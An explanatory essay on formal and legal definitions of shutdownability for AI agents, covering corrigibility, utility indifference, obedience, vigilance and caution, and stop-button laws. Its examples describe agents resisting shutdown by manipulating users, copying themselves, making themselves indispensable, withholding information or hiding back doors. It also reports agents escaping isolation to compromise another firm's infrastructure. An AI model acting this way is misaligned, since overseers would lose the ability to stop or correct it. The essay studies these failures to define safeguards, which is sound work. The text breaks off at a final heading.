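# Behavioral definitions of shutdownability for AI agents

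## Two ways to say that an agent can be shut down

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that people can switch off, that does not work against them when they try, and that is still good at its job. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing the web, writing code or steering a robot, in pursuit of a goal. Many systems do not pose this problem. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, cannot interfere with its own off switch, so only the people who run it determine whether it stops. A more capable agent could copy itself to another server or persuade its operators not to stop it. Many goals would give it a reason to do so, because it could do little to achieve them once it was off.

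Lawmakers have begun to require a way to stop AI systems, mostly without specifying what that involves. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) quotes the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and objects that an agentic system may get round an attempt to halt it. Because a working button is not enough, shutdownability requires both that authorised people can stop the agent and that the agent does not work against the stop. Researchers have defined this property precisely in several ways, and they disagree about whether a definition should describe what is inside the agent or only what the agent does.

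### The problem in its standard forms

Most of the literature starts from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four criteria. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help, its programmers when they try to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

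Soares and colleagues chose shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a small model of the other forms. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets three requirements for an agent: it shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it otherwise pursues goals competently. The agent must not try to cause the pressing because an agent that gained from shutdown might misbehave on purpose to frighten people into pressing the button. The competence requirement is needed because an agent that does nothing would meet the other two, and developers may settle for unsafe agents if the only safe ones they can build are useless.

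Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a shutdown request, which people can make in any form. Thorstad also drops the ban on an agent causing such a request, because an agent about to do something catastrophic might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Thorstad doubts, too, that the shutdown problem is as hard as the literature on it suggests. That dispute needs a definition as much as the engineering does, because nobody can say how often agents fail to be shutdownable without first saying what counts as failure.

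### Five terms

The running example in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) is a highly competent future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. This example illustrates several of the ideas below.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for everything it might observe. One policy for the chatbot is to avoid influencing the user's decision and then follow the user's instruction. Another is to manipulate the user and then do the opposite of the instruction.

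*Expected utility* is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a user is equally likely to gain one unit from more conversation or to lose one, and that stopping is worth zero. If the chatbot respects and obeys the user, those who would gain let it run and those who would lose stop it, so the expected utility for the user is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. An expected-utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its own utility function. The problem arises because this chatbot's utility function counts minutes of conversation.

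A *trajectory* is one possible course of an agent's operation, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) writes ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ for a trajectory of length two, in which an agent makes five paperclips in the first timestep, makes four in the second, and then shuts down.

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories, for example, a 0.6 chance of ⟨5, shutdown⟩ and a 0.4 chance of ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩. An agent that is unsure when people will stop it is always choosing between lotteries. In Thornley's framework, the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs.

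An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. Suppose the chatbot charms its users so much that nobody asks it to stop. A log of its behavior then contains no refused requests, because it contains no requests. Let H=0 mean "someone requests shutdown". Under the intervention do(H=0), a request arrives despite the charm, and we want to know what the agent would do then.

### Form and conduct

Soares and colleagues wrote their formal requirements as conditions on a utility function U. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down when the shutdown button is pressed, and no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It must make the agent build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise $U_N$, the programmers' first attempt at specifying the task. These requirements all concern what U rewards, so they don't apply to a system that has nothing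 corresponding to U.

A definition can use internal features of an agent, such as its incentives or intentions. The informal criterion that an agent must not "attempt" to manipulate its programmers concerns the agent's intentions, and Carey and Everitt say that formalising it directly would probably require a formal theory of intent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds corrigibility from a ranked set of utility functions, with the ordinary task utility last, so the task counts only once the safety terms are satisfied.

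The best-known design of this kind is utility indifference, which goes back to the philosopher Stuart Armstrong. The obvious way to build U is to use the task utility $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility $U_S$, which rewards stopping, if somebody does. But suppose the agent expects 10 units in the first case and 2 in the second. It will then pay something to keep people away from the button. Raise the shutdown payoff to 15 and it will pay something to get the button pressed. Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the shutdown side, which for each first action $a$ the agent might take is

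$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their three-step model, such an agent shuts down when it observes a press and beforehand will not give up any task utility merely to change the probability of a press.

The same balancing can also lead the agent to build things that people cannot shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the task is worth 10 units if the software ignores shutdown commands and 9.99 if the agent takes the trouble to make it obey them. Suppose also that runaway machinery would be so harmful after someone presses the shutdown button that the shutdown utility falls to −1,000. The compensating term then rises to 1,010, which brings the total on the shutdown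 side back to 10. The agent has exactly the prescribed utility function, yet it prefers the machinery that nobody can stop because that option is worth 0.01 units more. It would have the same preference however large the penalty was. By contrast, people can stop MuZero without having given it a compensating term.

A behavioral condition avoids this mismatch because it constrains what an agent does, or would do in specified circumstances, without mentioning any internal mechanism. Carey and Everitt's own definition, shutdown instructability, is a requirement on the agent's policy and its consequences. Roughly, the agent must stop when asked, leave people able to ask at the right moments, and be able to stop without doing harm. They prefer this kind of definition because people can test it without access to the agent's internals, and because it does not assume a particular design, such as an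 agent that maximises utility.

Both reasons carry more weight for agents that developers train than for agents they write by hand. Thornley notes that even the engineers who oversee deep learning have little idea what goes on inside the systems it produces. A developer cannot open a trained model and check the compensating term, but can ask the model to stop and see what happens. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models from different companies. Shutdown instructability is only partly testable from behavior, because parts of it refer to what is good for the human.

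There is still a serious case for looking inside the agent. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". If a toaster design burns the bread, they say, the answer is not to add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. An agent that behaves well only because it has no way to resist would satisfy a definition based only on its record, but it would stop satisfying that definition once someone left it a way to resist. The "would do" part of a behavioral condition partly addresses this problem, because the specified circumstances can include ones in which resistance would succeed. But the condition then covers situations nobody has observed, so it loses some of its advantage in testing.

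In the POST-agency paper, Thornley defines "preference" purely in terms of behavior, although the word sounds like it refers to something internal. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Neutrality, Thornley's condition that an agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between trajectory-lengths, is therefore a claim about choices and requires no view about what produces them.

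### Proofs that start from different agents

The choice of definition matters more because researchers prove results about different kinds of agent. One of Thornley's theorems helps to explain why they do. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can discover from zero to five facts in a short trajectory or in a long one, and among trajectories of the same length it prefers those with more facts. There are then 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Thornley proves that, under three ordinary-looking conditions, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In at least thirty pairs, then, it prefers either the short trajectory or the long one, and so, given some further conditions, it will try to cause or prevent shutdown when it gets the chance.

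To escape, a designer has to give up one of the three conditions. Utility indifference gives up the one Thornley calls Option Set Independence, which says that an agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other options are available. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options even after one of them is improved. In Thornley's example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No assignment of utilities fits this pattern, because pistachio would have to equal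 both kinds of mint while one kind of mint was worth more than the other.

An agent model is the set of assumptions a proof makes about how an agent decides. One proof assumes an expected-utility maximiser, whose preferences are complete. Another assumes an agent whose preferences are incomplete because it has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley argues that competent agents in real use always choose between lotteries that give some chance to all the same trajectory-lengths, and that the second agent's preferences over those lotteries are complete. But the second agent still ignores how likely each length is, so it violates Independence, one of the axioms behind expected-utility theory, and the two models remain incompatible.

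Designers may still want both mechanisms. Thornley presents the POST proposal as a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown, and points out that even a patchy aversion would help the third line hold. A designer unsure which safeguard will survive training has the same reason to consider adding a compensating term. It is harder to make a single safety claim for the whole system. Combining the premises of the two proofs doesn't work, because one requires complete preferences and the other requires incomplete preferences. No agent can have both, so the combined theorem would be vacuously true and wouldn't apply to the designer's agent.

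The proofs for the two agent models might share a behavioral condition as their conclusion. If each model separately implied the same statement about behavior, a designer could rely on that statement for any agent that fits either model, without knowing which. It is harder to say how far this holds for a system in which both mechanisms work at once. Carey and Everitt already use their definition to compare four algorithms, but all four maximise some expected quantity, so the comparison does not cover both agent models.

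The existing proofs also reach different conclusions. For utility indifference, Carey and Everitt prove a weak form of shutdown instructability under four assumptions, which includes the agent stopping whenever a request actually arises. Thornley proves neutrality, then adds an assumption about how the agent chooses to prove that it does not resist shutdown when resisting would require giving something up. An agent could satisfy Thornley's conclusion and still keep running, for example because the code meant to halt it is faulty. The most obvious candidate for a shared conclusion is therefore the requirement that the agent stop when an authorized person asks it to.

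## Stopping when asked

Carey and Everitt give the name obedience to stopping on request, the simplest behavioral condition, and write it as

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

Here π is the agent's policy, S=0 means that the agent has shut down, and do(H=0) is an intervention in which someone requests shutdown. Under this intervention, the agent shuts down with probability one. Only requests from people entitled to make them should count, since Perez reports that one agent shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

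Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, obedience on distribution:

$$P^{\pi}(S \neq 0,\, H=0) = 0.$$

Weak obedience requires only that, in the situations that actually arise under the agent's policy, there is no chance that someone requests shutdown and the agent keeps running. Obedience implies weak obedience, because supposing that someone asks changes nothing when they actually do ask, but the converse does not hold.

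### Requests that never arrive

Suppose the chatbot from the running example has 1,000 users. Of the 500 who are hard to charm, 250 ask it to stop, and it stops every time. It charms the other 500 so thoroughly that none of them asks it to stop. If one of them did, the chatbot would open a new chat window and continue.

The log shows 250 requests and 250 shutdowns, so the chatbot is weakly obedient. Now suppose that a request comes from every user. The chatbot stops for 500 of them and carries on with the other 500, so

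$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

It has never refused a request to stop, but it is only halfway to obedience. A chatbot that charmed all thousand users out of asking it to stop would also be weakly obedient, even if it would have refused every one of them. So is an agent whose stop command is buried in a menu that nobody finds, because nobody asks it to stop.

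Carey and Everitt's definition covers shutdown requests that nobody actually makes, because people can change their minds. If a policy would disobey in some circumstance, there is a possible person who asks for shutdown in exactly that circumstance and is badly harmed when the agent refuses. Suppose the circumstance has a 1% chance of arising, the agent is worth one unit to the person the rest of the time, and a refusal does them α units of harm. Their expected utility is 0.99 − 0.01α, which is negative once α is more than 99. Since α can be arbitrarily large, no chance of disobedience is small enough to be safe for every possible person, so the definition requires obedience with probability one.

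No language model could meet that demand if it is taken literally, because language models give nearly every possible output some tiny probability, including refusals to stop. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) raise this difficulty for a strict version of their own definition of safety in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. A developer would have to settle for a threshold just below one. The arithmetic above suggests that the more harm a refused stop could do, the smaller the chance of refusal has to be.

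### What has to stop

The agent in Carey and Everitt's model makes two decisions. The first, D₁, precedes any shutdown request and can influence both whether one is made and what happens afterwards. The second, D₂, is whether to comply. The shutdown event S is separate from both and covers the AI system "and any subagents". An agent that launches copies of itself is therefore disobedient if it agrees to stop when asked and ends its own process but the copies keep running.

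The same goes for the agent on the building site, described earlier, whose machinery ignores shutdown commands. Utility indifference allows this because, at D₁, the agent plans as if no request will come. A variant called causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, adds a score for how well the policy does its task supposing there is no request to a score for how well it shuts down supposing there is one. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for a request, however unlikely it is. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference gives full obedience under certain assumptions, whereas they could prove only weak obedience for utility indifference.

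Separating S from D₂ also makes obedience depend on the agent's surroundings, not just its policy. A request can cause shutdown directly, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot. Then S=0 even if the robot was about to refuse, so its policy is obedient as long as the plug is within reach. The same policy is disobedient on a server that nobody can unplug.

Carey and Everitt say that the question of what shutdown is has received only limited attention. It is hard to answer for today's agents, which typically consist of a model that produces instructions and a program that carries them out, often on different firms' servers. Perez lists six places where people could halt such an agent: the model, the program's connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. None of them is enough. If the model stops, instructions it has already issued may still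 run. If the program's server goes down, the program can restart elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it does not cancel orders the agent has already placed.

Carey and Everitt write that, on shutdown, an agent would ideally "cease its influence on the world" and hand control back responsibly. That can't be meant literally, since an email the agent sent this morning still influences whoever reads it. A more workable standard requires the agent to stop ongoing activity but not to undo completed effects. If the agent has scheduled a job to send invoices every Monday, the job has to stop, but nobody needs to recall last Monday's invoices.

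It is harder to decide whether S should include work that an agent passes to others. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during an internal test, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Stopping one agent in such a group may not stop the work. If S covers only what an agent has launched itself, then an agent that hands its task to another agent and shuts down counts as obedient, even though the work people wanted to stop continues. But if S covers everyone the agent has ever asked for help, then the agent counts as disobedient if a courier delivers a parcel it ordered after it has shut down. A reasonable compromise is for S to include any AI system that is still working on a task the agent gave it.

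### Stops that take time

Some systems cannot safely stop at once, such as Carey and Everitt's example of a system in charge of an electricity network. Perez describes the same problem in process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

Obedience alone doesn't determine how quickly an agent must stop. If S=0 means "off at once", an obedient grid controller may black out a region on request. If it means "off eventually", a controller that takes a month to hand over control is also obedient. The definition of S=0 therefore has to include a deadline and the steps the agent may take before it. For example, it could require that human operators have control of the grid within fifteen minutes, and that until then the controller takes only the steps on an agreed handover list. People need to fix the deadline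 and the list beforehand, because an agent that judges for itself how long a safe handover takes can always decide that it needs longer.

Gunter and colleagues' definition can include such details. They model the agent as moving through a set of states, where its current state and its action determine the probability of each next state. The designer marks some states as safe, and an agent that enters a safe state cannot leave it. The safe states might be those in which the agent has switched itself off or has given people control for the rest of the run. The designer can also set stricter conditions, such as counting a shutdown only if it comes within five minutes of deployment, or only if the agent has created no remote subagents, though Gunter and colleagues admit that subagents may be hard to quantify in practice.

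They then measure safety in two ways. For highly capable agents pursuing a known reward, a setting is (N, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of the best achievable reward reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. For a fixed policy, such as a particular language model, they use the probability that it ever reaches a safe state. The second measure suits language models better because it tolerates a small chance of failure.

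Neither measure depends on whether anyone has asked the agent to stop, so an agent can easily satisfy them without responding to requests. Gunter and colleagues point out that any setting passes the first measure if the agent has a 1-in-N chance of landing in a safe state at every step. If N is 1,000 and the agent never stops any other way, it runs for 1,000 steps on average, with a 37% chance of still running after 1,000 steps and a 5% chance after 3,000. Someone who asks it to stop, whether at step 400 or step 4,000, waits another 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues agree that this would not be an adequate solution. They also acknowledge that their definition lets an agent resist for a while and put improper pressure on the person deciding whether to stop it, provided that it shuts down later.

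Choosing a smaller N would limit the delay, because the bound applies from every state, whether or not anyone has asked the agent to shut down. With N = 600, an agent that takes one step per second would shut down an average of at most ten minutes after a request. But it would also work for an average of at most ten minutes before shutting down unprompted, so it would be useless for running a power grid.

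The obvious fix is to require that once an authorised person asks the agent to stop, however that request came about, the agent reaches a designated safe state within a set time and with at least a set probability. This adds a deadline and a small allowed chance of failure to Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. Gunter and colleagues kept their definition simpler because they wanted to prove when an agent that is safe in one setting stays safe in a similar one.

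### Legal duties to stop

The stop-button clause in the EU AI Act mainly requires a mechanism. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, "as appropriate and proportionate", interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. The clause also requires a result, that the procedure "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act neither defines a safe state nor specifies how a system reaches one. The clause also sets no condition on what the system does before anyone tries to use the button. A system that talked its overseers out of pressing the button could still have a compliant one, although Article 14 separately requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

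The Act's preamble comes closer to a behavioral condition. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and is "responsive to the human operator". Responsiveness is behavioral because it concerns what the system does. However, a recital only guides how the articles are read and creates no duty of its own.

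The stop-button duty does not apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its start date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by EU product legislation.

Other laws focus more on the outcome than on the stop button. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only the European, Korean and Vietnamese requirements are aimed at systems in operation. In Korea, the head of a central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. These duties to bring about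 a stop fall on people, so a firm can do its best to comply while its agent keeps running.

The wording closest to Carey and Everitt's S comes from S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill defined "full shutdown" as the model, its training and all derivatives under the developer's control ceasing to operate. It also told developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is the power-grid problem. But because the definition covers only derivatives "controlled by" the developer, it seems to leave out the copy people would most need to stop, one that has got onto somebody else's server.

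Lawmakers could make the European clause require an outcome without much redrafting. When an overseer uses the stop procedure, the system and everything it has set running would have to reach a specified safe state within a specified time. Providers could test this before selling a system, at least in the situations they thought to try.

### Obedient agents that nobody stops

An agent that always shuts down when asked can still do harm by preventing the request. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an AI system first chooses whether to manipulate its operator and then whether to shut down. The operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not. Without manipulation, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, but after manipulation they may want it and fail to ask.

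A utility-indifferent agent manipulates the operator here because doing so increases its task reward, and then does what the operator says. Causal indifference leads to the same policy. The agent would stop on any request, so it satisfies the full condition and not just the weak one. But when the operator wants shutdown and fails to ask for it, they lose four units of utility. On average, the policy is worth −¼ to them, whereas switching the agent off at the start would have been worth zero. The missing condition is vigilance, Carey and Everitt's term for the operator asking for shutdown whenever, given the information they have, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it.

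## Making sure the right request is given

A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever they should. Carey and Everitt require the agent to behave so that the human is vigilant. A further requirement, caution, deals with cases where stopping the agent would itself cause too much harm. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

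### The definition in full

Their causal model is a chain from the agent's first decision (D₁) through the human's request (H), the agent's decision whether to comply (D₂) and shutdown (S) to the human's utility (U). It covers a single request, but it also fits an agent that runs for months, because one can treat each moment as a new problem in which D₁ stands for everything the agent has done so far.

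Let i be the information the human has when deciding whether to ask, and let $U_{S=0}$ be the utility the human would get if the agent were off. The human is vigilant if

$$E^{\pi}[U \mid i] < E^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

In words, they ask whenever continuing is worse than stopping. A policy ensures vigilance if this holds with probability one. A policy is cautious if

$$E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0,$$

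where zero is a neutral outcome for the human.

The expectations in the vigilance condition depend on what the agent actually does, not on what the human believes it does. Suppose a coding agent hides a back door in every program it writes, without the programmer knowing. Letting it continue is worse in expectation than shutting it down, so a programmer who doesn't ask it to stop is not vigilant, and the agent has failed to ensure vigilance. Unnecessary requests don't violate the condition, so someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant with any agent, though the more a human knows about what the agent will do, the less often they need to ask.

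In the chatbot example, half the users value the conversation at +1 and half at −1, and stopping is worth 0. In Carey and Everitt's formal version, manipulation reverses the request, so users who want to stop ask to continue, and vice versa. The chatbot can manipulate users or not, and can then obey the request or do the opposite, which gives four policies.

| Policy | User who likes talking | User who doesn't | Average | Obedient | Ensures vigilance |
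|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | +1 | 0 | ½ | yes | yes |
| Manipulate, obey | 0 | −1 | −½ | yes | no |
| Don't manipulate, do the opposite | 0 | −1 | −½ | no | yes |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | +1 | 0 | ½ | no | yes |

All four policies are cautious, because stopping is worth 0 to everyone. Only the chatbot that leaves its users alone and obeys them is shutdown instructable.

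The chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask serves them as well as the honest one, because the two reversals cancel out. It also ensures vigilance. A user who dislikes the conversation gets talked into asking for more, but the chatbot then stops, so the user loses nothing by not asking it to stop. Ensuring vigilance is therefore a weaker requirement than not manipulating people. The policy fails only on obedience, since under do(H=0) the chatbot always keeps running.

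### Why the human does not lose on average

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero. They prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. We can follow the proof by sorting the situations the human might be in (the possible values of i) into those where continuing is worse than stopping and the rest.

1. Where continuing is worse, the human asks for shutdown, because they are vigilant.
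2. The agent then stops, because it is obedient. The human gets exactly what stopping would give them, so $E^{\pi}[U \mid i] = E^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i]$.
3. In all the other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so $E^{\pi}[U \mid i] \geq E^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i]$.
4. The inequality in step 3 therefore holds everywhere, and it survives averaging over all the situations:

$$E^{\pi}[U] = \sum_i P^{\pi}(i)\,E^{\pi}[U \mid i] \;\geq\; \sum_i P^{\pi}(i)\,E^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i] = E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

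The second equality holds because the human has their information before the agent stops, so stopping can't change how likely each situation is. The last inequality follows from caution.

Step 2 shows that situations where continuing is worse than stopping never arise under such a policy. The agent would already have stopped in them, so continuing would mean staying stopped, which can't be worse than stopping.

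The proof relies only on requests that people actually make, so weak obedience would be enough. The result is also modest, since an agent that switches itself off as soon as it starts is beneficial as long as its absence harms nobody. The guarantee applies only to average utility. If an agent adds one unit of utility in 99% of cases and loses fifty in the remaining 1%, and the human can't tell the cases apart, its expected utility is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, and the human has no duty to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt assume that U already reflects any dislike of risk.

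### An agent nobody can afford to stop

Suppose an agent has rebuilt a company's payroll system so that only the agent can run it. Stopping the agent would cost the company 10 units, because nobody would get paid this month. Letting it continue would cost 1 unit in inflated fees. The agent is obedient because it would stop if asked. But a vigilant manager only has to ask when continuing would be worse for the company than stopping, so here the manager never has to ask. The company loses 1 unit and has no better option left.

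Caution rules this policy out, because $E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] = -10$. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by arranging things so that no sensible person would want to shut it down.

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without disutility, but their formula is weaker because it is an average and includes any good the agent has already done. If the payroll agent had first saved the company 12 units, stopping it would leave the company at 12 − 10 = 2, and the policy would be cautious even though the company would be just as dependent on the agent. One could try to fix this by limiting how much worse stopping may be than continuing (here the difference is 11 − 2 = 9 units). But that would also exclude an agent that is simply very useful, since people lose a lot when they switch one off.

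An agent can also fail to be cautious without doing anything to make itself indispensable. The grid controller, for example, blacks out a region if it stops abruptly. The remedy in that case is the agreed handover described earlier.

### Corrigible and still harmful

Good conduct by the agent cannot replace vigilance and caution. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit implies the other. The proof uses a one-round game in which an assistant can act immediately and disable its off switch, wait for a human to approve or stop it, or switch itself off.

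An assistant can be corrigible without benefiting the human. Suppose the task is worth −2 to the human, stopping is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits for approval, says only true things, has no avoidable side effects, and carries out the task once approved. It meets all of Soares and colleagues' criteria that apply in a single round, and the human ends up with −2. Conversely, suppose the task is worth a small positive amount and stopping is worth nothing. An assistant that disables the switch and does the task leaves the human better off but is plainly not corrigible.

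This doesn't contradict Carey and Everitt's result. The human in the harmful case is not vigilant, since they approve a task worth −2 when they could have had −1. Caution fails too, because −1 is below zero. Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's result to prove that the corrigible assistant is beneficial if the overseer is vigilant and stopping does no harm on average.

However, Nayebi assumes the overseer is vigilant, while Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure this. An assistant that reports truthfully to an overseer who approves everything without reading it may satisfy Nayebi's criteria, but it is not shutdown instructable if the task is harmful.

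### When people change their minds

If weak obedience is enough for benefit, the stricter version needs another justification. Carey and Everitt justify it with *non-obstruction*, an idea from a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner. Roughly, an agent is non-obstructive if people would still control it if they had wanted something else. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents, and the researcher Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to get it.

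To make this exact, Carey and Everitt say that a policy weakly outperforms shutdown if

$$E^{\pi}[U] \geq E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}].$$

The inequality has to allow equality. Otherwise, an agent that always stops on request would fail the definition with a user who always wants it off, because the two sides are equal for that user. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper, uses the same inequality sign in its definition.

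Non-obstruction holds the agent's policy fixed and varies the human, both in what they value and in when they ask for shutdown. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown after every one of them. If the set included every possible change, no agent that ever runs would pass, because the human could come to hate the agent and never ask it to shut down. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that leave the human vigilant wherever they were vigilant before.

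The policies that are non-obstructive for every change of this kind, they prove, are exactly the obedient ones that ensure vigilance.

One direction reuses the benefit proof. An obedient agent is still obedient after the change, because do(H=0) supposes a shutdown request regardless of how the human would have decided, and what the human values comes after shutdown in the causal chain. Vigilance is assumed to still hold. Steps 1 to 4, which don't require caution, then give $E^{\pi}[U] \geq E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$.

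For the other direction, Carey and Everitt show that any lapse leaves some possible person badly off. If the agent would sometimes refuse, that person is someone who asks it to shut down when it would refuse, as in the earlier arithmetic on refusals. If the agent sometimes leaves the human failing to ask when they should, they keep the human's behavior the same but make the human lose α units whenever the agent keeps running in one of those situations. Even if that happens only 1% of the time, a large enough α makes the agent worse than no agent. This change counts as vigilance-preserving because the human already wasn't vigilant in those situations.

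So Dennis was partly right. Obedience and vigilance are the only way to achieve this kind of non-obstruction, but non-obstruction is weaker than shutdown instructability because it doesn't require caution. For example, the payroll agent can be non-obstructive even if it leaves the company 1 unit worse off and stopping it would leave the company 10 units worse off.

The restriction to vigilance-preserving changes leaves out some people one would want to protect. A user who enjoys the chatbot counts as vigilant because they have no reason to ask it to stop. If they gradually come to regret the hours they spend on it but never get round to saying so, the change doesn't preserve vigilance, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Yet this seems a likely way for people to lose control of a product designed to hold their attention.

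### Guessing right is not enough

Both obedience and vigilance require somebody to watch the agent, which is impractical for many jobs. An alternative is an agent that decides for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given the human's information, whether or not anyone asks it to. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. A policy that is shutdown aligned and cautious is also beneficial, by nearly the same proof.

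But an aligned agent can obstruct people. Imagine a chatbot that ignores all requests but has a perfect record of which users like talking to it. It runs for those users and stops for everyone else, so the average user gets ½, the same as with an honest and obedient chatbot. Then everyone's tastes reverse, and the users who no longer like the chatbot ask it to stop. It still follows its old record, so it runs only for the users who now dislike it. The average user now gets −½, compared with 0 if the chatbot were switched off and ½ with the obedient chatbot.

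Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. It is shutdown aligned because it always stops for the users who dislike it. Suppose users come to care only about being obeyed, which is worth 1 to them, while being disobeyed is worth −1. The chatbot always disobeys, so users get −1. If it were switched off whatever they asked, half of them would get what they requested and half would not, for an average of 0.

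Carey and Everitt prove that an aligned policy is also weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, doesn't always shut down, has full control over whether it stops, and remains unsure enough about what the human wants. An agent that can't rule out that it should stop can be aligned only by letting the human give an accurate answer and then acting on it. The result doesn't apply to the chatbot with the perfect record, because it is never unsure.

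### What a shutdown instructable agent may still do

Carey and Everitt admit that their definition permits some manipulation. An agent could manipulate a person's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown, provided that it does enough good to compensate. In their example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 units and the manipulation does 20 units of harm, letting the agent continue is worth 80, so a vigilant human does not need to stop it. The human would prefer the cure without the manipulation, but vigilance only requires comparing continuing with stopping. Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation has no such exception.

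Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance at least can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This is mostly right for threats. If the agent would carry out its threat when stopped, stopping it does harm, so the agent isn't cautious unless it has done enough good to offset that harm. If the threat is a bluff that keeps people from stopping a harmful agent, the agent hasn't ensured vigilance.

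Their claim seems too strong when an agent withholds information. Suppose one job in ten will go badly wrong, and an agent discovers which ones but says nothing. The bad jobs are worth −5, the others +1, and a stopped job 0. A human who can't tell the jobs apart expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from letting a job continue, so they count as vigilant even if they never request shutdown. If the agent stops on request and stopping is harmless, its policy is shutdown instructable. Had the agent spoken up, the human would have stopped the bad jobs and averaged 0.9 per job. The agent avoided those shutdowns by keeping quiet, and the definition allows this because vigilance is assessed using the information the human has.

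Carey and Everitt say that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and interaction. Consider an agent that lists risky changes in a daily report and then makes them unless someone objects. It may be shutdown instructable with an engineer who reads the report and stops the harmful changes, but it isn't with a manager who never opens the report. A developer therefore can't certify the agent without saying what kind of overseer it needs.

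This is inconvenient for anyone selling one model to millions of people, but it seems to locate the problem correctly. The developer could make the agent wait for somebody to respond before each risky change, so that the manager's inattention would do much less damage.

### Knowing what is good for people

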